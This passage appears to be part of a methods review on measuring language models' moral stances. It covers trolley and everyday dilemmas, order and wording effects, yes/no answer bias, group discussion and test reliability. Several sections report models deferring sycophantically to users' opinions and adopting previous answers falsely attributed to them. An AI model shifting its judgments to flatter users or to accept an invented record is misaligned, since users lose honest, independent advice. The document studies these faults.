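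New facts had a much larger effect, up to 0.66 points on the everyday dilemmas. It is reassuring that facts moved the models more than opinions did, but another model had written these facts to change the tested model's mind, and many ended in a leading question. For instance, a manager who had asked about relaxing standards for a struggling employee said they had no time to help and asked whether relaxing the standards wouldn't make more sense. Some of the effect may therefore be deference to a user who plainly wanted a different answer.

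### How much of the change is noise

Tennant and colleagues ran each version once, citing the cost of running more. They used temperature 0 and a fixed seed (a number that sets the sequence of random draws). Temperature 0 doesn't remove all variation, and they never re-sent an identical conversation to measure what remains. The flip rates for order and for splitting the arguments therefore include an unknown amount of variation that neither caused.

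The small-talk result can't serve as the missing control because it is an average, while the order result is a count of flips. If small talk had flipped 10% of recommendations, half in each direction, the average would hardly have changed. The flip rate for small talk would have been a useful noise floor for the other two.

Noise can't explain all the flips, however, because random flips should not favor whichever argument came last. The table shows the factor by which each condition multiplied the odds of a more favorable reply, calculated from the coefficients that Tennant and colleagues report. A value of 1 means no effect.

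| Model | Argument for the action last, both in one message | Argument for the action last, separate messages | User for the action instead of against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.02 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.04 | 1.64 | 1.61 |

The order of the two arguments had no significant average effect on any model when both came in one message, but all four models leaned toward the later argument when they came in separate messages. For three models, this lean was about as strong as the effect of the user's opinion, although the headline figures of 22% for order and 6.5% for opinion make order look far more important.

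The order of two arguments is plainly irrelevant within one message, but less clearly so across messages, because the user raises the second argument after reading a reply to the first. Doing so may signal disagreement or show which point weighs more with them. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that users might raise points in later turns to persuade the model. If the models interpreted the second message that way, part of the order effect is deference to the user.

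A user's opinion can also be relevant to an everyday dilemma. One case in the collection concerns a couple deciding whether to use a surrogate mother, and the right advice depends partly on what they are comfortable with. In the switch dilemma, the user's comfort should have little influence on who dies, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to trolley cases. Spelling out the arguments might have a weaker effect there, because they appear often in training data, or a stronger one in a model whose verdict is nearly tied.

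### Opinions and nudges in trolley-style choices

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, came closer to the trolley problem and also measured the noise. They asked five models which of two groups to save from death, such as three men or five women. Some prompts included a cue favoring one group, for example "I personally would prefer to save" that group, and others included the same cue favoring the other group. They repeated each comparison eight times and balanced the order of the options.

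Adding a cue shifted the share of choices for a group by 15.0 percentage points on average across seven kinds of cue. Re-running the prompts without a cue shifted it by only 1.1 points, so the effect is real. The 1.1-point shift is in a share averaged over many trials, so single verdicts may have varied much more. The task is not fully a sacrificial dilemma, because the model chooses whom to rescue and doesn't have to approve of killing anyone.

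Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7% went in the opposite direction from the cue, and for GPT-5.2 without reasoning the figure was 75%. Because such reversals can cancel out other shifts in an average, Claude Opus 4.6's near-zero response to user opinions in the DeepMind study could mean that it ignored them, or that it followed some and resisted others. On the AI-agent dilemmas, it seemed to move away from the opinions of users who opposed the action, but this effect was not statistically significant.

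How often an opinion changes a verdict also depends on how firm the verdict was, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out for factual questions. If a user's objection lowers the log-odds of "yes", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.5, a model that would have answered "yes" half the time now does so 38% of the time, while one that would have done so 99% of the time still does so 98.4% of the time. Only the first model would look sycophantic, even though both gave the objection the same weight. GPT-4o and o1-mini differed in firmness by about this much on the switch dilemma, so comparing how often each gave in to a user would reveal little about which was more deferential.

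### Counterarguments and invented answers

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 78 dilemmas, some of them trolley problems. The models answered on a seven-point scale between two options. For seven of the models, they read the probability of each answer directly from the model's scores, which avoids most sampling noise. They then presented each dilemma again with a reminder of the model's answer and an argument for a different point on the scale.

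The models' average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way toward the position argued for when that position was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. On these figures, a model that starts at 5 would end up between 4.0 and 4.4 after an argument for 3, at or near the midpoint. One that starts at 6 would stay above 5 after an argument for 2. Counterarguments, like rewordings, would therefore mostly overturn verdicts that were already close to the midpoint.

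Wang and Koch treat this as a human-like reluctance to accept distant views. They checked whether the arguments for distant positions were worse, and ratings of persuasiveness explained little of the pattern. But a careful adviser might reasonably accept a good argument for a small revision more often than a good argument for a reversal, and the experiment measures how far models move without testing whether they should have.

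In their next experiment, they removed the argument and falsely told the model that its previous answer had been a different point on the scale. GPT-4o then favored the invented answer over its original one 90% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 80% of the time and Qwen-2.5 every time. For the other five models, the rate ranged from 12% (GPT-5.4) to 42% (Qwen-3.7-Max). GPT-4o's rate fell to 44% when they attributed the same answer to the user, and to 17% when they attributed it to another AI. In a smaller test, removing the word "your" from "your previous answer" cut GPT-4o's rate from 81% to 13%.

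Adopting an invented answer is a clear fault, because the invented answer gives the model no reason to change its judgment. Newer models have reduced this fault but not eliminated it. The verdict may not reverse, since the invented answer could be just one point from the original. The fault adds to the case for retesting only in fresh conversations, since a model that adopts an answer it never gave will probably also stick to one it gave by chance.

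### Personas and group discussion

An operator can instruct a chatbot to answer as a particular kind of person. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) cites several studies in which an assigned political ideology or cultural background shifted models' moral decisions, but most of them varied only one trait at a time. One of Blandfort and colleagues' cues told the model it belonged to one of the two groups, and this cue was among the least likely to backfire. Neither result gives a flip rate for the switch or footbridge dilemma under different personas. Such a rate would need careful interpretation, because a model that approves of the push when told to play a utilitarian and rejects it when told to play a Kantian is following instructions, as the two chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' experiments did.

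The evidence is better for group discussions of sacrificial dilemmas. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate the acceptability of the sacrifice from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies exchanged views for six rounds, with instructions to seek consensus, and then each rated the sacrifice privately. The researchers ran every trial three times.

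Discussion raised the odds of a more favorable rating by a factor of about 1.8 in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge, where someone harms the victim directly. Every model's ratings shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas such as the switch.

In one discussion, two copies of a model considered a dilemma in which a wartime doctor forces a parent to choose which of two children he will experiment on. If the parent refuses, he will take both. The ratings rose from 2 to 3, 4 and 5 and then stayed there, while each copy praised the other's points. The copies did produce arguments that were missing from the first reply, so some of the shift could be a response to reasons. But the models working alone wrote only one reply. Without a condition in which a single copy reconsiders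 its answer six times, it isn't clear whether the shift comes from discussion or from a longer conversation.

A group whose members disagree from the start puts more pressure on a verdict. Wang and Koch had one copy of a model judge a dilemma, read arguments from three other copies with assigned positions, and judge again. When all three argued against its first answer, the two least capable models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, gave that answer a probability below one half in 91.5% of trials. The five more capable models did so in 41.5%. When at least one of the three agreed with the first answer, the more capable models on average became more confident in it.

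### One dilemma after another

People's verdicts on one trolley case affect their verdicts on the next. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* cites several studies in which participants judged pulling the lever less permissible after considering the push. Judgments of the push depend less on the order. Someone who has just condemned the push tends to condemn the lever too, but someone who has approved of the lever doesn't usually go on to approve of the push.

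Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that philosophers are as susceptible to order effects as anyone else. Philosophers rated the two acts as morally equivalent 54% of the time when the switch came first and 73% when the push did. For people outside academia, the figures were 53% and 68%. They followed up with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, making half of the participants wait 15 seconds and encouraging them to consider other versions of each case. Neither this nor expertise on trolley problems reduced the order effect.

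A newcomer who approves less of pulling the lever after considering the push may have learned something from comparing the two. That would hardly justify the same change in philosophers who already knew both cases, or in language models, whose training data includes many discussions of both.

Whether models show the same asymmetry is an open question. A direct test would put the footbridge dilemma before the switch in one conversation, reverse the order in another, and compare both with fresh conversations. None of the studies described here ran this test. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), which tested models on dilemmas about honesty, lists the effect of a sequence of dilemmas among the things it did not investigate. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is also unsettled whether order and wording effects are larger in models than in people.

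Indirect evidence makes some carry-over likely. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models gave substantially different probability estimates depending on whether related questions came before or after the estimate. One of Blandfort and colleagues' cues was a set of three solved examples in which the smaller group was saved. Reasoning weakened the effect of a user's stated preference but greatly strengthened the effect of these examples. But researchers wrote the examples to favor the same choice, while a model's own earlier answers would usually be more mixed.

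Carry-over could distort a dilemma battery in a misleading way. Suppose that a model answers "yes" to each of $n$ dilemmas with probability $p$, and that any two answers in the same conversation have correlation $\rho$. The share of "yes" answers then varies between conversations with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

With 20 dilemmas and $p = 0.5$, this is 11 percentage points if the answers are independent and 24 points if $\rho = 0.2$. In the correlated case, answers within a conversation would agree with each other more than independent answers do. That could look like a coherent moral outlook, but the next conversation might produce an equally coherent, opposite one.

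Asking each dilemma in a fresh conversation removes this problem, and *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) recommends repeating identical prompts in this way. It is less realistic, though, since a user who has just asked about the lever may well ask about the push next. Shuffling the dilemmas within a conversation keeps any one of them from always coming first, but it doesn't remove carry-over. To measure how much earlier answers matter, researchers can run the battery many times in separate conversations and many times in shared ones, then compare the results.

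## Estimating a stance from many forms of the same question

A model whose verdict depends on the form of the question may still have a steady leaning on the dilemma itself. To find out, a researcher can ask about the dilemma in many forms, chosen so that the effects of form cancel out, and check whether the leaning that remains, which is the model's stance, is stable.

The best evidence that stances exist comes from the largest study of this kind, *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026). Huang reported first results in July and later extended the study to ten models in 23 configurations, each combining a model with a reasoning setting. Huang adapted one dilemma and took 19 others word for word from *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the paper in which Cheung and colleagues discovered the bias toward "no".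 The dilemmas include ones about a lifeboat, a ransom and the killing of a tyrant, but neither trolley dilemma.

In each story, one option leads to the better overall result and the other follows a moral rule. Huang calls the first option the sacrificial action, though the term seems to fit some of the stories only loosely, such as one about a tax. Several models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis uses the other 18.

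### Ratings on a scale

Huang first avoided yes-or-no questions and asked for ratings, such as how morally acceptable the sacrifice is on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions combined two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should"), two directions (a high number could mean acceptable or unacceptable) and two things to rate (the sacrifice and the alternative). That makes 24 forms, or 12 pairs in which only the option being rated differs. If $a_f$ is the rating of the sacrifice in pair $f$ and $c_f$ the rating of the alternative, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the stance is

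$$\theta = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f=1}^{12}(a_f - c_f)$$

A model that gives the sacrifice 7 out of 10 and the alternative 4 out of 10 has a stance of 0.3 on that pair. The scale runs from −1 (fully against the sacrifice) to +1 (fully for it). A model that favored high numbers would rate both options highly, and subtracting one rating from the other would cancel out that bias.

The ratings were fairly consistent. After Huang removed sampling noise, a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied across forms with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. Its stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 points. Generalizability compares the two kinds of variation:

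$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dilemmas}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{dilemmas}} + \sigma^2_{\text{forms}}}$$

For GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, the standard deviation was 0.62 between dilemmas and 0.10 between forms, so $G$ is about 0.97. Across the 23 configurations, $G$ ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, so a single form chosen at random would rank the dilemmas in much the same order as the average of all the forms.

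Resampling a single form would have missed most of the remaining variation, because sampling noise accounted for only 9.8% of the variance across forms in the median configuration.

Some of the remaining variation may not be a fault. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for 45% of the variance between forms. A model could reasonably rate these wordings differently if its stance is that some acts are acceptable but not required. Huang treats the wordings as logically equivalent, which would make such a model look less coherent than it is.

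A high $G$ also does not establish which side a model takes on a close dilemma. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a stance of +0.04 on a dilemma about a rope ladder, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across forms, so a single form could easily put it on either side. Its stance on the Robin Hood dilemma was −0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the choice of form hardly affects which side it appears to take.

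Both numbers in the ratio matter. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open-weight model, gave ratings that varied by only 0.20 across forms, no worse than some of the leading models. But without reasoning it rated nearly every dilemma close to the midpoint, which left little room for variation across forms, and $G$ was only 0.28. Another small model, Qwen3.6-35B, did distinguish between the dilemmas, but its stances varied by 0.40 across forms.

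### Pairs of opposite questions

Huang then asked for yes-or-no verdicts in pairs that differed by one word: "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE" the sacrifice. "Yes" favors the sacrifice in the first question and opposes it in the second. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the sacrifice when "yes" expresses that verdict, and $p_-$ the probability that it does so when "no" expresses it. Then the stance $z$ and the form bias $b$ are

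$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the "approve" question 30% of the time and "no" to the "oppose" question 90% of the time, so that $p_+ = 0.3$ and $p_- = 0.9$. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model rejects the sacrifice, and one who asked only the second would conclude that the model strongly favors it. Together, the answers give $z = 0.2$, a slight leaning toward the sacrifice, and $b = -0.6$, a strong bias toward the word "no".

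A stance of 0 can come from answering at random or from always giving the same answer. A model that answers by coin toss has $p_+ = p_- = 0.5$, so $z$ and $b$ are both 0. A model that always answers "no" has $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 1$, so $z$ is again 0 but $b$ is −1.

It follows from the definitions that the sizes of $z$ and $b$ can never add up to more than 1. Averaging the two questions therefore doesn't fully remove a strong bias, because the bias leaves the stance little room to show. With "yes" listed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an average $b$ of −0.91, the largest in the study. It answered "no" about 95% of the time, whichever verdict that expressed, and its stance on the average dilemma could be no larger than 0.09 in either direction. (Huang's software could extract complete sets of answers for only 43% of the planned comparisons on this configuration, so the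 exact figure is less certain than the trial count suggests.)

### Word, position or verdict

A bias toward "no" in such a pair could have several causes. The model may favor the word "no", or whichever option comes last, since "no" usually follows "yes". It may also tend to reject whatever the question proposes, regardless of how the rejection is worded.

Huang asked each pair with the answers in both orders to separate the effect of position from the rest of the bias. If $b_{\text{yes first}}$ and $b_{\text{no first}}$ are the biases in the two orders, then half their sum is the bias due to the answer itself, and half their difference is the bias due to its position. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, these were −0.40 and −0.33. They added up to −0.74 with "yes" first, but mostly cancelled with "no" first, leaving about −0.07. A test that used only the "no or yes" order would therefore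 have found almost no bias, even though both biases were strong.

This part of the study used neutral labels to separate the choice of a word from the verdict it expresses. The prompt told the model to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Combining the two questions, the two meanings of the letters and the two orders gives eight versions. The affirmative answer favors the sacrifice in four versions and opposes it in the other four, so a model that always follows its stance answers affirmatively half the time. A model that always chooses "A" also answers affirmatively half the time, because "A" means yes in half of the versions. Only a model that tends to affirm regardless of the letter, its position or the question does so more often. Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment and measures it on the same scale as $b$, from −1 (always negative) to +1 (always affirmative).

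The table shows average biases across the 18 dilemmas for some of the configurations. Negative numbers indicate a bias toward "no" or the negative answer in the first, second and last columns, and toward the last option in the third. The first column is the sum of the next two, apart from rounding.

| Configuration | Bias with "yes" first | Part due to the answer | Part due to position | Verdict attachment with A and B |
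|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
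| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

In the first three rows, the bias toward "no" nearly disappeared when letters replaced the words. These models were responding to the printed answers, not rejecting what the question proposed. Of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 without reasoning also favored the letter "B".

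GPT-5.6 Luna is the more troubling case because it passed the usual check. Reversing the question and the order revealed hardly any bias, yet Luna gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time when the answers were letters. One explanation is that Luna is biased toward both affirming and the word "no", and the two biases cancel when the answers are "yes" and "no". Another is that translating a verdict into a letter creates the bias, in which case the ordinary question was not masking one. Luna gave similar results with the labels "1" and "2" (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39), so the effect is not specific to letters. Claude Sonnet 5's bias, by contrast, appeared with letters and numbers but not with plus and minus signs.

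Huang's July results suggested that leading models had little or no verdict attachment. The larger values in the table all come from models Huang added later, which is a good reason not to generalize from this set of models to the next.

A further test showed that the numbers also depend on how the researcher reverses the question. Instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", Huang rewrote the whole question, so that one version asked about taking the sacrificial option and the other about taking the alternative. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from 0. A bias toward "no" of −0.29 also appeared on the ordinary yes-or-no questions, where there had been almost none, so neither the attachment nor the bias can be a fixed trait of the model.

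The rewriting increased Claude Haiku 4.5's bias toward "no" and also shrank its average $z$ from −0.24 to −0.02, as one would expect if a stronger bias leaves less room for the stance to affect the answers. Its ranking of the dilemmas changed less, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two versions. For a heavily biased model, yes-or-no pairs are therefore more reliable for ranking which sacrifices it favors than for judging whether it favors sacrifice overall.

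### Susceptibility and decisiveness

The average bias depends on which dilemmas a researcher picks. A model with a firm view on every dilemma will barely be affected by the form of the question, while the same model may look badly biased on a set of close calls. Huang's solution is to fit a curve that relates each verdict to the stance from the ratings:

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

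The susceptibility $m$ is how far the form of the question shifts the stance, in points on the rating scale. The decisiveness parameter $s$ describes how sharply the verdict changes as the stance crosses zero. The name is slightly confusing because a small $s$ means a decisive model.

The values $m = -0.1$ and $s = 0.2$ are close to those for the word bias of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning. With these values, a model whose stance on a dilemma is exactly 0 endorses the sacrifice 38% of the time when "yes" expresses that verdict and 62% of the time when "no" does, a gap of 24 percentage points. When the stance is 0.6, the same bias produces a gap of only 5 points, between 92% and 97%.

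Decisiveness is distinct from the temperature setting, since $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every model ran at temperature 1. Huang could read the scores for each answer directly in the two open-weight models. Their sampling behaved as temperature 1 predicts, while $s$ was just under 0.3 and roughly halved when the models reasoned first.

The fit helps explain why an average bias can be close to zero. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had 17 of its 18 dilemmas close enough to a tie for a bias to show, yet its fitted word susceptibility was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash had three such dilemmas, so its near-zero average is weak evidence of how it would respond to harder ones. Huang's article calls the first model genuinely robust, but the technical supplement gives a more cautious reading, in which the data allow a susceptibility anywhere from −0.12 to +0.09. The label also applies only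 to yes-or-no answers, because the model had an attachment of +0.22 when it answered with letters.

Huang tested the curve's predictions on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5. Before looking at any of the new verdicts, Huang used the curve, with the ratings and the old values of $m$ and $s$, to predict an average word bias of −0.44 and an average position bias of −0.37. The observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. These predictions were good, but reusing the earlier averages (−0.40 and −0.33) would have been less accurate for the word and more accurate for the position. For individual dilemmas, the predicted and observed biases correlated only weakly (0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the position), so the curve is a poor guide to how wording will affect a model's answer to any one dilemma, though it is a reasonable summary of the model's behavior across a set of them.

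### Decisions in the model's own words

Researchers can avoid any effect of the answer words and letters by leaving them out. Huang asked the models, in twelve differently worded requests, to state in their own words what they would do. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then classified each reply as for the sacrifice, against it or undecided. The OpenAI judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the models tested, so it classified some of its own replies.

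This produced 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. Among the 22,471 replies that both judges scored as decisions, they always agreed on which side the reply took. On GPT-5.5's own replies, the two judges' classifications matched 99.9% of the time. Changing the order or names of the categories didn't reverse any of the judges' decisions. The remaining disagreements were about whether a reply had committed to a side. Huang checked 120 difficult cases by hand and also found this hard to judge.

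The free-text decisions agreed well with the ratings. Huang correlated the two across the 18 dilemmas within each configuration, and the median correlation was 0.87 (range 0.77 to 0.94). The stances from the yes-or-no pairs agreed equally well. This agreement is the strongest evidence for stable stances, because a rating, a balanced pair of verdicts and a free-text decision share few sources of error.

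Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, for example, answered "no" to almost everything when "yes" came first, yet its free-text decisions correlated with its ratings at 0.84. Anyone who saw only the yes-or-no answers would have concluded that the model had no view on these dilemmas, or that it rejected every proposal.

However, a correlation would not reveal a uniform shift. A model could rank the dilemmas identically in both tests and still choose the sacrifice more often when answering in its own words. Huang's wording may also have contributed to the high rate of clear decisions, since at least one of the twelve requests told the model "You must decide". Ordinary users don't usually demand a decision, and may well get a less definite reply.

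Huang nevertheless recommends free text as the remedy, with replies judged separately and undecided ones counted as undecided. Where a fixed answer is unavoidable, Huang advises balancing the questions, adding neutral labels and reporting the spread between forms alongside the stance.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before the answer reduced the largest biases toward "no". With "yes" first, the bias fell from −0.91 to −0.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 for Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.4 mini, which had almost no bias without reasoning, favored "yes" by 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of position, but the effect of the word remained.

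With Luna, more reasoning made no visible difference to the ordinary bias, which stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. But verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort, an improvement that the yes-or-no questions alone would not have shown.

A model can do almost no reasoning even when reasoning is turned on. In one configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens and used a median of seven. At low effort, it used none in 96.5% of its calls. The "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" conditions in a comparison may therefore be practically the same, as Madur's figures for this model also suggested.

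Reasoning can also change the stance. Between no reasoning and high effort, the average stance moved toward the sacrifice by 0.19 in GPT-5.4 mini, 0.19 in Luna and 0.10 in GPT-5.5, while the Claude models showed no clear shift. On one dilemma about a medicine, GPT-5.4 mini reversed its stance, from −0.32 to +0.67. Both stances were steady across forms of the question, so the reversal did not come from the variation between forms that the method was built to remove. A claim that "GPT-5.4 mini opposes the sacrifice" would therefore be incomplete without the reasoning setting.

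### How far the evidence reaches

Consistent ratings across separate calls show a stable response to the story, but they don't by themselves show anything more. Huang argues in a July paper that they are evidence of an internal moral scale, because separate calls have no mechanism for agreeing with each other. But every call uses the same model and the same text, and that alone could produce agreement. The dilemmas come from published research, as Huang points out, so the training data may include them, possibly along with people's opinions about them. A model that reproduced the usual human view of each case would give ratings just as coherent as those of a model that weighed the harms.

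Gemini 3 Flash's results are some evidence against this explanation, at least for that model. On a dilemma about Rwanda, its stance was +0.99, while every other configuration's stance was against the sacrifice. Its written reasons also supported the better overall result, and its free-text decisions agreed with its ratings. It was evidently not repeating the common view, though it could have been repeating another familiar argument.

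None of the 24 versions of the question changed the story, so a stance that stays the same across them might still change if someone retold the events or described them from another person's point of view. Each trial was a single message with no earlier conversation, so the results do not cover a user who argues back or states an opinion. Stability in one respect doesn't guarantee stability in others. After the training that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave Gemma-4 4B, the model's verdicts depended less on the order of the options, but it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%).

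The 1.35 million calls measure the answers to these dilemmas very precisely, but any conclusion about dilemmas in general rests on 18 cases. Those cases contain only 12 separate stories, because several stories appear in two or three versions, for instance one in which an action causes the harm and another in which an omission does. Huang's error margins treat all 18 cases as independent, so they are probably too narrow. In Huang's simulation, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time, even without this overlap between cases. Wider margins would not cast doubt on the largest biases, but they could on many of the small ones.

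Finally, the stance is a position on a model's own scale. A rating of 7 out of 10 may express firm approval in one model and mild approval in another, so two models with a stance of +0.3 may favor the sacrifice to different degrees. Comparing forms or dilemmas within one configuration avoids this problem. Such comparisons are enough to establish that a model can have a stable stance on a particular story, but whether its stances form a moral profile depends on how they relate across stories.

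## Whether a dilemma battery reveals a stable moral profile

Researchers who give a model a dilemma battery usually want to describe the model, not just its answers. They combine the answers into a score and conclude, for example, that the model "leans utilitarian". One argument against drawing that conclusion from a single run goes as follows:

1. A moral profile is a lasting disposition.
2. A model with a lasting disposition gets similar scores when researchers repeat the battery or give it an equivalent one.
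3. Some models' scores change when researchers do this.
4. For those models, a single run does not establish a moral profile.

A model with a lasting moral disposition can still score differently each time if the test is poor, just as a faulty bathroom scale can show different readings for someone whose weight hasn't changed. Unreliable scores therefore remove the evidence for a stable profile without showing that there is none.

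### How lasting a disposition has to be

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether even people have stable moral traits. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments that situationists cite against such traits. People were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics of situationism dispute the experiments or redefine traits so that behavior can vary with the situation.

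Researchers could also define a model's profile relative to particular situations, but a profile defined too narrowly becomes trivial. A tendency to answer "yes" to one exact prompt is easy to establish but not very informative. The claim that a model "leans utilitarian" is more interesting because it predicts answers to other wordings and other dilemmas, so the tendency has to hold across those too.

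Himmelreich treats the existence of such a disposition as a hypothesis that gains support if differently worded prompts give the same result. GPT-4o's results were consistent across wordings on only one of the two trolley dilemmas. It rejected the push at least 97% of the time under all four wordings. But it answered "yes" to pulling the lever in 14% of requests when the prompt only named the trolley problem, and in 100% when the prompt described the scene. Most replies to the shorter prompt were refusals or took no side.

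Himmelreich sees two ways to read such results. The model may have a steady leaning that some prompts hide by triggering refusals, or it may construct each answer from the prompt and have no underlying leaning. The data don't show which is right. On either reading, it would be a mistake to treat the 14% as GPT-4o's moral profile.

### Random error in a single score

A lasting disposition produces similar scores only if the scores contain little error. Classical test theory, the traditional framework for psychological tests, divides an observed score $X$ into a true score $T$, which is the average over endless repeats, and a random error $E$. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

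$$R = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Consider a hypothetical battery of ten dilemmas in which a model has a 57.5% chance of answering "yes" to each. (That was roughly GPT-4o's share of "yes" among its clear verdicts on the switch dilemma in the test by Pfeffer and colleagues.) If the answers are independent, the score from one run has a standard deviation of

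$$\sqrt{\frac{0.575 \times 0.425}{10}} \approx 0.16$$

or about 16 percentage points. The model would endorse most of the sacrifices in 57% of runs, reject most of them in 21% and split evenly in the rest. Two research teams that each ran the battery once would put the model on opposite sides about 24% of the time.

The error is smaller for a steadier model. A dilemma with a "yes" probability of $p$ contributes a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is half its flip rate under resampling. With $n$ dilemmas and an average flip rate of $f$, the standard deviation of the score is therefore

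$$\sigma_E = \sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}$$

The table applies this formula to a ten-item battery, using flip rates from earlier tests.

| Source of the flip rate | Average flip rate | Standard deviation of one run's score |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical model | 49% | 16 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Huang's retest | 14% | 8 points |
| The least steady configuration in Madur's test | 5% | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Huang's retest | 1% | 2 points |

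Repeating the battery also reduces the error. For the hypothetical model, a researcher would need about 17 runs to bring the 95% margin of error below 7.5 points, the distance between 57.5% and an even split.

Reliability also depends on which models a study compares. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 13 points and each score has an error of 16 points, $R$ is about 0.4. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, $R$ is about 0.8 with the same battery and error. A reliability coefficient from one group of models therefore may not apply to another.

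Low reliability limits how well scores can predict anything else. If true scores on the battery and true scores on some other measure have a correlation of $r_{\text{true}}$, researchers should expect to observe

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

where $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Psychologists call this loss attenuation. Suppose a model's true score completely determined how it advised users, and researchers could measure that advice without error. A battery with a reliability of 0.40 would still correlate with the advice at only $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$. A weak correlation may therefore be the fault of the battery.

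Longer tests are more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is $k$ times as long:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

With five times as many items, a reliability of 0.40 rises to $2.0/2.6 \approx 0.77$, and the highest possible correlation with another measure rises from 0.63 to 0.88. This calculation assumes that the new items measure the same thing as the old ones, equally well and with independent errors. The errors won't be independent if the conversation includes the model's earlier answers.

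### Error that repetition leaves in place

A true score in this sense need not be a correct one. It is only what the model would average over endless repeats, so it includes any bias that the wording produces every time. If $S$ is the score without that bias and $B$ is the bias, the average score over $k$ runs is

$$\bar X_k = S + B + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} E_i$$

As $k$ grows, the random errors average out, but $B$ stays the same size.

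Suppose the hypothetical model's 57.5% is its score on a balanced set of questions, and that it also has a bias toward "no" of 0.3 on Huang's scale, close to what Huang measured for Claude Opus 5 without reasoning. In a battery where "yes" always endorses the sacrifice, this bias lowers the score by 15 points, to 42.5%. A thousand runs would measure that score to within about one point, so the model would appear, with high confidence, to be on the wrong side of 50%. Reversing half of the questions would cancel the bias's effect on the score.

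A test-retest study would not reveal a bias that stays constant within each model. If these biases differ between models, they make the models' scores differ in the same way every time, so they count as true variance and raise the reliability coefficient.

Repetition also can't make up for a small set of dilemmas. If the chance of "yes" varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average over ten randomly chosen dilemmas estimates the model's general leaning with a standard error of about 9.5 points, even if the researcher repeats each dilemma many times.

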